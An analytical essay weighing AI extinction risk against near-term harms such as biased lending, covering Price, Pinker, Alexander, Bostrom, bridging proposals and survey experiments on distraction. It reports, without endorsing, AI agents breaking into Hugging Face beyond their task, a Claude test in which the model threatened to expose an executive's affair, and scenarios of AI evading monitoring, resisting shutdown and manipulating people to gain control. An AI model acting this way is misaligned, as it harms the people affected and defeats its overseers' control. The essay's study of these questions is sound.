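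The comparison also works only because both harms are deaths. Comparing extinction with unfair loan decisions would require a common measure for lives and dignity, which Müller and Spielkamp think cannot exist.

The argument from neglect was strong in 2014, when Bostrom's book came out and very few people worked on controlling superintelligence. It is weaker now that the leading laboratories employ safety teams and legislators propose bans, though companies have also put far more money into making AI more capable.

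### How low the bar should be

A more modest argument is only that people should take the danger seriously. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was arguing against the *Nature* editorial that opposed talk of an AI doomsday. In the paper's 2023 preprint, he acknowledges that he developed the argument from a paper he had written with the historian Matthew Connelly.

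Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned his managers that the seals could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it would be too cold to fly. The managers at first agreed, but gave way after NASA officials said they were appalled. NASA's management was aiming for a failure risk of one in 100,000, but its engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100.

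Price proposes the accident rate of commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could end the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. The comparison is loose, because that is a risk per flight and humanity will not develop superintelligence millions of times. Still, even the 0.001% risk in the earlier example is 100 times this limit.

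Meeting such a low threshold justifies only a proper assessment of a danger. A one in 10 million chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 800 expected deaths, and many present harms kill more people than that. Price would prefer a single research community to deal with both kinds of risk, and doesn't ask for superintelligence to come first.

Price thinks people who dismiss an existential risk need to be much surer of themselves than people who warn of it, because wrongly dismissing one could mean losing everything. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a real one is worse.

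This argument holds as long as a false alarm does little harm. Funding a few unnecessary research grants would do little. But New Humanist points out that frightened democracies sometimes adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and a false alarm that led to such measures could do lasting damage.

### Whether anyone can know the odds

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) reports that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points," a phrase Robbins (2026) quotes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary of the two men's quarrel.

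Hinton's estimates illustrate Pinker's point. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling 10% within 20 years reasonable, and as saying in April 2024 that the risk was more than 50%. Elsewhere he has said 10% within 30 years without strong regulation, and 10% to 20%. Hinton has explained that the lower figures allow for the views of colleagues who worry less. That is sensible, but an estimate that changes so much depending on how far he defers to colleagues isn't a measurement. Other experts disagree even more widely. The median in one 2023 survey was 5%, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought an asteroid strike was more likely. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that he would rank the danger with an alien landing.

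Pinker blames the method. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that believers start with a couple of assumptions and then throw in "one dubious assumption after another". Suppose, for example, that catastrophe requires five steps. If each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is 33%, Alexander's upper figure. If each is 10% likely, the chance is 0.001%. Two reasonable people could disagree by that much about each step, and their final estimates would differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

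Price replies that the engineers at NASA's supplier had no large statistical trials either. People who manage risks often have to rely on rough and contested expert judgements, and doing nothing is also a choice. But Boisjoly had some evidence, because he had examined damaged seals from earlier flights. The nearest equivalent for superintelligence is a case such as the Hugging Face break-in, which involved much weaker systems. Price's reply justifies a serious assessment, but it can't show that superintelligence should come first, because if we count only people now alive, that depends on whether the chance is nearer to 1% or to 0.001%.

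### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The argument from stakes might also prove too much. In a story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal an immense reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. Pascal doesn't believe him, but as long as he gives the promise some chance of being true, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. By the same reasoning, anyone could justify banning almost any technology by describing a big enough disaster it might cause.

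Price concedes that this is a reasonable worry about his principle, but answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny", so nobody is asking the public to act on a one-in-a-trillion chance. That will satisfy people who trust the estimates, but Pinker doesn't trust them.

Those who count only people now alive have a better defence. At most eight billion of them can die, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of that amounts to less than a hundredth of one expected death, which everyone can ignore. If 10 quadrillion future lives count, the same chance amounts to 10,000 expected lives lost, and the figure has no fixed upper limit if people might settle other galaxies.

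### Whether superintelligence makes sense

Other critics think the idea itself is confused. On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker 2026), calling such debates a spectator sport, but he defended his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied at length.

Pinker's first objection is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single scale running from animals, through dull and clever humans, to machines that know everything. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. An essay in Persuasion similarly calls intelligence a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue.

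Alexander answered that his argument needs only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and the expectation that later models will continue the trend. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. He also recalled a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines could never be larger than humans because some things are tall and thin and others short and fat, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. He reminded Pinker of Pinker's doubts about further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Since then, an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

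Alexander is more convincing in this exchange, because anyone can check whether a machine outperforms the best humans one domain at a time, without a single scale of intelligence. Pinker's point about experiment is stronger. A system that has to wait for laboratory results, or for people to react, can't advance as fast as it can think, and the delay might give people time to notice what it was doing. A common factor in test scores also doesn't show that a machine that excels at mathematics will be good at seizing power.

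The Persuasion essay also argues that AI self-improvement cannot accelerate indefinitely, because nearly every real-world process eventually levels off. Self-improvement probably will level off, but not necessarily at the human level. Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that within a year AI went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times, which is not possible with diplomacy. The example shows that human ability is not a natural limit, though progress may be slower where practice is harder.

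A superintelligent machine might not seek power over people. Pinker thinks that stories such as the paperclip machine confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026), a blogger who claims no expertise, considers this idea too unclear to have predicted anything.

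The debate then turns to what it means for a machine to want something. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dismiss the question whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a matter of definition. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer affects what we should predict. It doesn't affect predictions about chess moves, since Stockfish will take an undefended queen whatever we call its state of mind. But Stockfish has never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it, so ruthless pursuit of a narrow goal need not lead to self-protection. OpenAI's agents, however, broke into Hugging Face to look for something that would help with their assigned task. This is a real example of a harmful means to an ordinary end, and it didn't require any desire for power.

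Pinker and Alexander are closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Pinker admits that he underestimated both language models and the recklessness of the companies that release them. He worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal liability and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow down. They disagree mainly about whether the danger justifies slowing the technology itself.

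### Whether machines could do without people

Another common objection is that AI needs electricity, cooling, specialised chips and technicians. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that in most scenarios people could stop a murderous machine by cutting off any of these. Like Richards and his co-authors, it adds that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve the people it depended on. The essay therefore gives priority to cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power networks, and to companies that dismiss workers before AI can do their jobs.

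Swoboda and colleagues replied to Richards that a superintelligence could persuade people to give it what it lacked. Robbins summarizes Alexander as giving a simpler answer, that people will hand over the power themselves. An off switch protects people only if they are willing to use it, and a hospital or bank that ran on an AI system would hesitate to turn the system off, especially if nobody was sure that anything was wrong.

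The Live Science essay partly concedes this. Its author thinks advanced AI would be most likely to gain control through influence, by misleading people and manipulating institutions, and an AI that could do that might use the same methods to keep its electricity on. He also claims only that AI will depend on people for the foreseeable future. That dependence is a good reason to doubt an overnight takeover, but a weaker reason to doubt a gradual one that happens as people automate more of the economy.

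### What a ban would cost

Someone could accept the danger and still think prohibition would sacrifice too many benefits. The Persuasion essay points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, or even a universal vaccine. It lists asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and mass starvation among the other threats AI might help avert.

Part of the reply is that much of this does not require superintelligence. The Live Science essay's examples of valuable AI are AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, and a weather model, and neither is close to superintelligence. The prohibition that the Future of Life Institute called for in October 2025 was also conditional, so it would delay the benefits of superintelligence without necessarily preventing them.

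A different worry is that no country would stop developing superintelligence while its rivals carried on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium would serve a state's own interest, because a state gains from winning the race only if it can control the superintelligence it builds.

Delaying superintelligence could mean that cures come too late for people who die in the meantime. Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, now takes this loss very seriously. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who already exist and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, going ahead increases average life expectancy even if the chance that it kills everyone is as high as 97%. In round numbers,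 if a person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence but would live for 1,400 if it went well, a 3% chance of success gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than 40.

His more complicated models allow for progress in safety research and for people who value the near future more than the distant one. These models also often favour accepting a high risk. For many settings, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that it left out important factors, including the perspective from which the aim is to minimise existential risk. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström was unpersuaded and called the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

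Bostrom's paper shows that the two ways of counting justify delays of very different lengths. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so a delay that removed a 1% risk of extinction, saving 80 million lives in expectation, would do more harm than good if it lasted longer than 16 months. If the delay removed a 20% risk, Alexander's lower figure, it would be justified for up to about 27 years. Once future generations count, almost any delay is justified. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify waiting more than ten million years. So people who reject longtermism can still put superintelligence first, but they have much less reason to support a long ban.

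### What the forecasts of late 2026 change

It has become hard to maintain that superintelligence is remote, which was for years the simplest reason to put near-term harms first. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which one ending has AI exterminating humanity in 2030. Alexander and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for superintelligence, although their median forecasts were somewhat later. That August, Bensinger and colleagues wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it took two decades.

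Executives now give such warnings too. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" in November 2026, after the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. Common Dreams reports that Hinton has given Congress "maybe a year" to act.

The sooner superintelligence is expected, the stronger the case for putting it first. The objection that nobody can see far ahead loses force when the event is only a few years off. Discounting, which gives less weight to losses the later they occur, also matters less. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a catastrophe 50 years away gets about 9% of its full weight, while one three years away gets 86%. If superintelligence arrives by 2030, the people at risk are roughly the eight billion now alive. If it were a century away, nearly all of them would be dead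 before it arrived, and the argument would have to appeal to the interests of future generations.

However, forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive do not show that it would be deadly. Kaplan thinks AI may already have reached something like human-level general intelligence, but he still regards extinction as a made-up risk. The dates are also uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Wiblin (2026) interviewed in July, believes people consistently make big mistakes about AI timelines, and lists 14. The Live Science article predicts that advanced AI will prove too expensive and end in "the great disappointment", although the autumn's mathematical results make it harder to believe that progress is about to stall.

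A short timeline also reduces what extra effort can achieve. If superintelligence is two years away, a government may still have time to pass a law on testing, but probably not to finish negotiating a treaty.

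## Arguments that the two need not compete

A law that makes companies test their systems could cover both bias and dangerous behaviour, so perhaps neither concern has to come first. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division into two camps a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. People who agree with them make three claims, often without distinguishing them: that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" are muddled, that near-term harms can themselves lead to an existential catastrophe, and that some policies help with both. One can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

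### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix up

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people use "near-term" and "long-term" to distinguish AI issues in four ways: by how advanced the AI is (capabilities), how soon it affects people (impacts), how sure anyone can be about the effects (certainty), and how large they could be (extremity). Each is a matter of degree. A single author can switch between them. Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by timing, as those society was already grappling with, but long-term issues by capabilities, as those that depend on much more advanced AI.

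The two standard examples, a lender's biased program and a superintelligence that takes over the world, differ on all four scales. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't fit this pattern.

| | Lender scores applicants by postcode | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Superintelligence takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Simple software | Advanced agents that already exist | Far beyond any existing system |
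| Impacts | Refusals now, with effects on family wealth that may last decades | Immediate | Date unknown, effects permanent |
| Certainty | Well understood, though hard to prove in one applicant's case | It happened | Disputed |
| Extremity | Serious for each applicant, and possibly for millions of them | Limited to the companies involved | Everyone |

The break-in was a loss of control, which people usually call a long-term concern, but existing systems carried it out. The lender's program is a typical near-term harm, yet its effects could outlast those of the break-in, because a family that can't buy a home has less wealth to pass on. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could become irreversible. Researchers who look only at immediate harms or only at advanced AI are likely to miss that question.

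Unclear labels also lead people to rebut arguments that nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon.

Clearer terms would prevent misunderstandings like this one, but they wouldn't settle what people should work on. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between certainty and extremity may be central to the divide, since people who want to prevent the worst outcomes often have to accept more speculation. People's priorities also depend on their values. Someone who thinks society should help the worst-off first will probably work on unfair lending wherever it falls on the four scales. Since 2020, many forecasters have come to expect superintelligence within a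 few years. That makes both concerns near-term in the ordinary sense, but people still disagree about which should come first.

### How near-term harms could lead to catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it cannot survive a shock it would once have withstood. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative route to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

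Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too distrustful to help restore order, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

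One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years. The argument holds only if the collapse is irreversible, which is the least supported part of the scenario. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test the idea and accepts that nobody yet has a good way to calculate the probability.

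Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more modest claim. A risk factor need not cause a catastrophe. It only has to make one more likely, or make people less able to respond, as a war between great powers would. One of their pathways runs from social media to a pandemic:

1. Social media companies earn their money from advertising, so they design recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts each user sees, to keep people looking.
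2. Anger holds people's attention, so the systems promote posts that provoke it. They also show people more of what they already believe.
3. The public becomes more polarised, false stories spread more easily, and trust in political institutions falls.
4. A dangerous virus appears. Fewer people follow advice on quarantine, masks and vaccines, and legislators who refuse to compromise are slow to act.
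5. The virus spreads further than it otherwise would have. If it is deadly enough, an outbreak that people could have contained becomes an existential catastrophe.

The first link describes a business model, and misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines is an example of the fourth. The last link has no example, because COVID-19 did not come close to ending civilisation. Pinker's complaint about piling one assumption on another applies to this chain as well as to arguments about superintelligence.

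A risk factor can matter even if its effect is small. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a pandemic will kill everyone this century, and that distrust raises that chance by a tenth. The extra risk is one in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. But the tenth is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one.

If this argument succeeds, it makes some near-term harms much more important but does not change the importance of others. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank AI's effect on relations between states highest, because an arms race could encourage developers to skimp on safety and could also lead to nuclear or biological war. They rank surveillance of citizens lower, since they connect it only with the risk of a permanent repressive regime, and they call all such comparisons speculative. Their diagram has seven kinds of causal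 link, none of which is algorithmic bias. Kasirzadeh likewise notes that not every social risk has existential implications. Someone the police wrongly arrest after a false facial recognition match therefore gains little from this argument, and could reasonably resent having to show that the arrest endangers humanity before it counts as important.

### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on why

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement. When people urgently need to act but can't settle a dispute about principles, they agree on what to do and leave aside their reasons. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. One person might support a law against AI-generated disinformation because it misleads voters now, and another because a society that can't agree on facts would handle superintelligence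 badly. Stix and Maas also see room for agreement on military AI, on publishing research that others could misuse, and on software that secretly manipulates people. Someone worried about privacy already objects to such manipulation, and someone worried about the far future fears that one generation could use it to impose its values on all later ones.

Some who argue that the two concerns need not compete expect a united community to have more influence. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited these weapons. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and missed a chance to promote responsible development. These are a few selected cases, and the missile scientists had a single policy to oppose, which made agreement easier.

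Four common proposals could each serve both sides:

| Measure | Use against biased lending | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Compare refusal rates for different ethnic groups | Check before release whether a model evades monitoring or resists being switched off |
| Incident reporting | Warn a regulator that a faulty update has refused thousands of people | Warn other companies that agents have escaped |
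| Liability | Compensate applicants and deter carelessness | Deter reckless tests |
| Transparency | Tell applicants why the lender refused them | Let outsiders examine a developer's safety tests |

Whether incident reporting and liability rules address both kinds of harm depends on their details. Somebody can report an AI agent's escape as an incident, but a lender's bias may never look like one, so the law would also have to require lenders to report each group's refusal rate. Liability suits the refused applicants, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction, and even a smaller disaster could cost more than the company responsible was worth.

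Transparency can also mean different things to ethics and safety researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) maps the research problems the two fields share. It found that ethics researchers want explanations that help people hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want explanations that help prevent failure. For example, a loan applicant needs to know that the lender counted her postcode against her. A diagram of which parts of a neural network became active would not help her, though it might help an engineer detect deception by the model.

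Stix and Maas anticipate this difficulty and warn that a sloppy agreement may rest on a principle such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything, instead of a certification scheme with named tests. They also regard such agreements as a stopgap. An agreement could break down as AI changes, or cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend assessing how likely and how serious a risk is separately from who benefits politically when people talk about it. Gebru may be right that executives use talk of superintelligence to avoid regulation, for instance, but superintelligence could still be dangerous. To assess the risks themselves, they suggest a risk matrix, a chart companies use to plot dangers by likelihood and impact. They tentatively place runaway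 AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Managers can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it, so admitting that a risk exists doesn't commit anyone to drastic action.

A chart of AI risks could make arguments more orderly, but it isn't enough to set priorities. "Low likelihood" covers both a 1% chance of extinction and a 0.001% chance, which can lead to opposite priorities. Sætra and Danaher also recognise that some critics think even putting extinction on the chart is political, and they doubt those critics would agree to fill one in.

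### Where the two still compete

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave aside cases in which the two fields' goals may be incompatible. There are several such cases, and they are the real test of the view that the two need not compete.

Work on superintelligence risk and work on near-term harms compete most plainly for money. A regulator that can afford 50 inspectors has to divide them, and an inspector who is comparing loan refusals can't spend the same week testing a frontier model. Kasirzadeh's proposals would not remove this conflict, because governments would have to pay for both central controls on decisive risks, like those on nuclear weapons, and many bodies that monitor accumulative risks in separate sectors and share what they find. Sharing a budget also requires each side to accept that the other's problem deserves some of it. Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp object in their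 AlgorithmWatch paper that longtermist calculations rule out such sharing. Bristow and colleagues add that people disagree even about how limited resources are, partly because they disagree about whether uncontrollable AI is likely.

Legislators' time is also limited. Sætra and Danaher suggest that the two sides could jointly support a bill that covers both concerns while politicians are interested. Such a bill might attract more votes, but it would also give opponents more to attack, and negotiators might drop one half to save the other. The Future of Life Institute asked for liability and watermarking in its 2023 letter, so a 2024 commentary from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, overstates the conflict when it claims that longtermists want the opposite of concrete rules for the systems that affect people today. But anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030 has a reason to use a year's only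 AI bill to prevent it.

Even people who all support audits can be forced to choose what the audits test. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that ethics researchers evaluate systems mainly for fairness, while safety researchers look for poor performance, misuse and behaviour that developers can't control. A system could pass either kind of audit and fail the other. For example, a chatbot could treat every ethnic group alike but deceive its developers, or a lender's program could work as its developers intended but discriminate. If a law requires only "an independent audit", a company can choose the kind it expects to pass.

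Open release is a harder case because it helps one aim and may harm the other. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can study the model for bias or adapt it without depending on a large company. Criminals can also adapt it, perhaps by removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall every copy. Giving approved researchers private access would allow more checks for bias, but it would not help a small business that wanted its own model. The developer would also still decide who counted as a researcher.

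Privacy can conflict with safety in a similar way. To catch someone using a chatbot to design a weapon, a company has to examine what its users type. Strict limits on this monitoring would protect the privacy of millions of innocent people but make the dangerous user harder to find.

A legislature could pass both a ban on developing superintelligence and a law on lending, but neither would substitute for the other. The ban would do very little for someone wrongly refused a loan, because the lender's program needs only simple calculations using a postcode and would remain legal. A laboratory could still build a superintelligence even if the lending law were perfect.

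### Whether there was ever one community to reunite

Some AI ethics researchers object to the idea of reconciliation itself. Bender (2023), in *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, denies that there was ever a single community to split. In the opening passage that OODA Loop republished, she also denies that there is a debate between two positions. She sees one group making a lot of noise about fantasies and another documenting actual harms. In her view, calling this a divide makes the groups look like equals and obscures the research the second group had already done.

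Bender is right about the history. Good's essay and *Gender Shades* belong to separate traditions, and neither broke away from the other. Her claim that people who worry about existential risk came late is less convincing. Sætra and Danaher quote her as calling them "johnny-come-latelys" and "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. The first description may fit Hinton, who began campaigning in 2023, but Good wrote about the danger in 1965. Whether the two positions deserve equal respect depends on the evidence for each, and loss of control has been harder to dismiss as a fantasy since the break-in at Hugging Face.

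But the groups have not had equal power. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that companies penalised people for raising concerns about algorithmic harms and now invest heavily in the other side's concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation, concede that confrontation may be more useful where compromise would let companies appear responsible without changing what they do.

None of this rules out the kind of agreement Stix and Maas propose, which doesn't require the two sides to respect each other's reasons. It does require some trust that neither side will drop the other's half of a joint bill once its own half is safe. A campaigner who believes the other side is acting in bad faith would do better to ask for two separate bills.

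## Experiments on whether talk of extinction lowers concern about near-term harms

The distraction hypothesis covers several claims, and the one about individuals is the easiest to test. It predicts that people who have just read about extinction will worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs than people who haven't. Two political scientists in Zurich tested this on more than 10,000 people in 2024 and found no consistent fall in concern. Later studies have mostly measured other effects, such as whether warnings about extinction persuade people or move them to act.

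### Five headlines and some questions

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part in more than one study. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

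Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. The second read five about near-term harms, the third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style. This probably also removed some of the alarm that a tabloid would have added.

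Participants then rated existential risks, near-term harms and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant how likely the problem was to occur within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. Study 1 used only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed likelihood with impact. Someone who was certain that AI would discriminate but expected little damage would have no obvious answer. Study 2 therefore asked about likelihood and impact separately, and Study 3 asked about all three.

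The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Without such an effect, the results for near-term harms would mean little, because participants might have ignored what they read.

### What happened to concern about near-term harms

A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, they would expect three or four results to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. They therefore also calculated p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

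| Rating of near-term harms after reading about extinction | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, Study 1 (five-point scale) | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Capability, Study 3 (five-point scale) | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, Study 3 (ten-point scale) | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, Study 2 (ten-point scale) | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, Study 3 (ten-point scale) | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
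| Impact, Study 2 (ten-point scale) | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact, Study 3 (ten-point scale) | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the increase in Study 1 clearly survives the adjustment. Reading about one danger of AI may make people more suspicious of AI in general.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which the distraction hypothesis predicts. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but is not very different from 0.049. One plausible explanation is that after reading about the end of humanity, people may still expect AI to produce biased decisions, and even expect more of them, but think they matter less by comparison. The rise in likelihood ratings in the same study fits this explanation, although it could easily be due to chance.

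In Study 3, however, the rating rose by 0.11. The results might have differed partly because Study 2 included British participants and each person rated one near-term harm chosen at random, whereas the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them. Chance could also explain some of the difference.

The impact scale is a crude measure. Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of near-term harms, which is odd if they took the words literally, since extinction would be far worse than any number of lost jobs. The ten-point scale may be part of the problem, because a participant who rates job losses at eight can rate extinction only two points higher.

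### Finding no effect and showing there is none

A change that isn't statistically significant could mean that the headlines had no effect, or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect one. To show that any effect is negligible, researchers have to decide how large an effect would matter and then show that the data rule out one that large.

Going by the published figures for Study 3, the 95% confidence interval for the change in impact (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The interval for likelihood is similar. If a fall of half a point on a ten-point scale would matter and a fall of a tenth wouldn't, Study 3 is good evidence that reading the headlines did not cause a fall that matters, though it can't rule out a very small one.

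Study 2 still counts as evidence, though. A simple average of the two results for impact is a fall of about 0.15 points. The data are compatible with anything from no change to a fall of about a third of a point, so any distraction effect would be minor.

The article's title is therefore stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi repeat the title's unqualified claim in their introduction and discussion, but in the results section they write more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes was similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems.

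Participants also still rated near-term harms above existential risks for both capability and likelihood, even right after reading about extinction. This result gives little support to critics who fear that a few frightening headlines will make the public forget about bias.

### A longer reading and a live audience

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer readings than five headlines. Between January and May 2026, they asked 100 Americans with no background in computer science to read excerpts from three texts: a research overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on tests in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the researchers kept the data from the 97 who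 passed a reading test.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can support the hypothesis of no change, so it helps to distinguish evidence of no change from an inconclusive result.

After reading, people had a more negative view of AI's overall effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely (the Bayes factor) if this view had changed than if it hadn't. People were also less confident that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. Their views about AI replacing human workers probably didn't change, since the data were seven times more likely if those views had stayed the same. It was unclear whether people changed their minds about the risk of humans losing control of AI, the main subject of much of the reading.

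This fits the Zurich results but adds little to them. The questions about work asked, for example, whether AI would be as good as doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years and whether participants would prefer it, not whether they feared for their jobs. No questions covered bias or privacy. The reading also mixed the two kinds of concern, because Hinton warned in the newspaper article that AI could flood the internet with false information. The analysis compared readers only with their own earlier answers, and for several topics the researchers asked different questions before and after, so part of any change might come from the questions.

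The experiment bears on another argument for putting near-term harms first, that talk of rogue machines helps companies escape blame. Participants read short stories about AI causing harm and ranked the user, the company and the AI system by responsibility. The alarming texts seem not to have changed how much they blamed the company, but the evidence is modest. The data were about three times more likely if the texts had no effect than if they had one. In the main part of the study, 718 other people read neutral explanations of AI that differed only in whether the language made the software sound human. When the researchers combined the results for the two kinds of software described, they found evidence that this difference had little or no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including how much participants blamed the company. The study tested readers in only one sitting, and such language might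 still help a company's lawyers.

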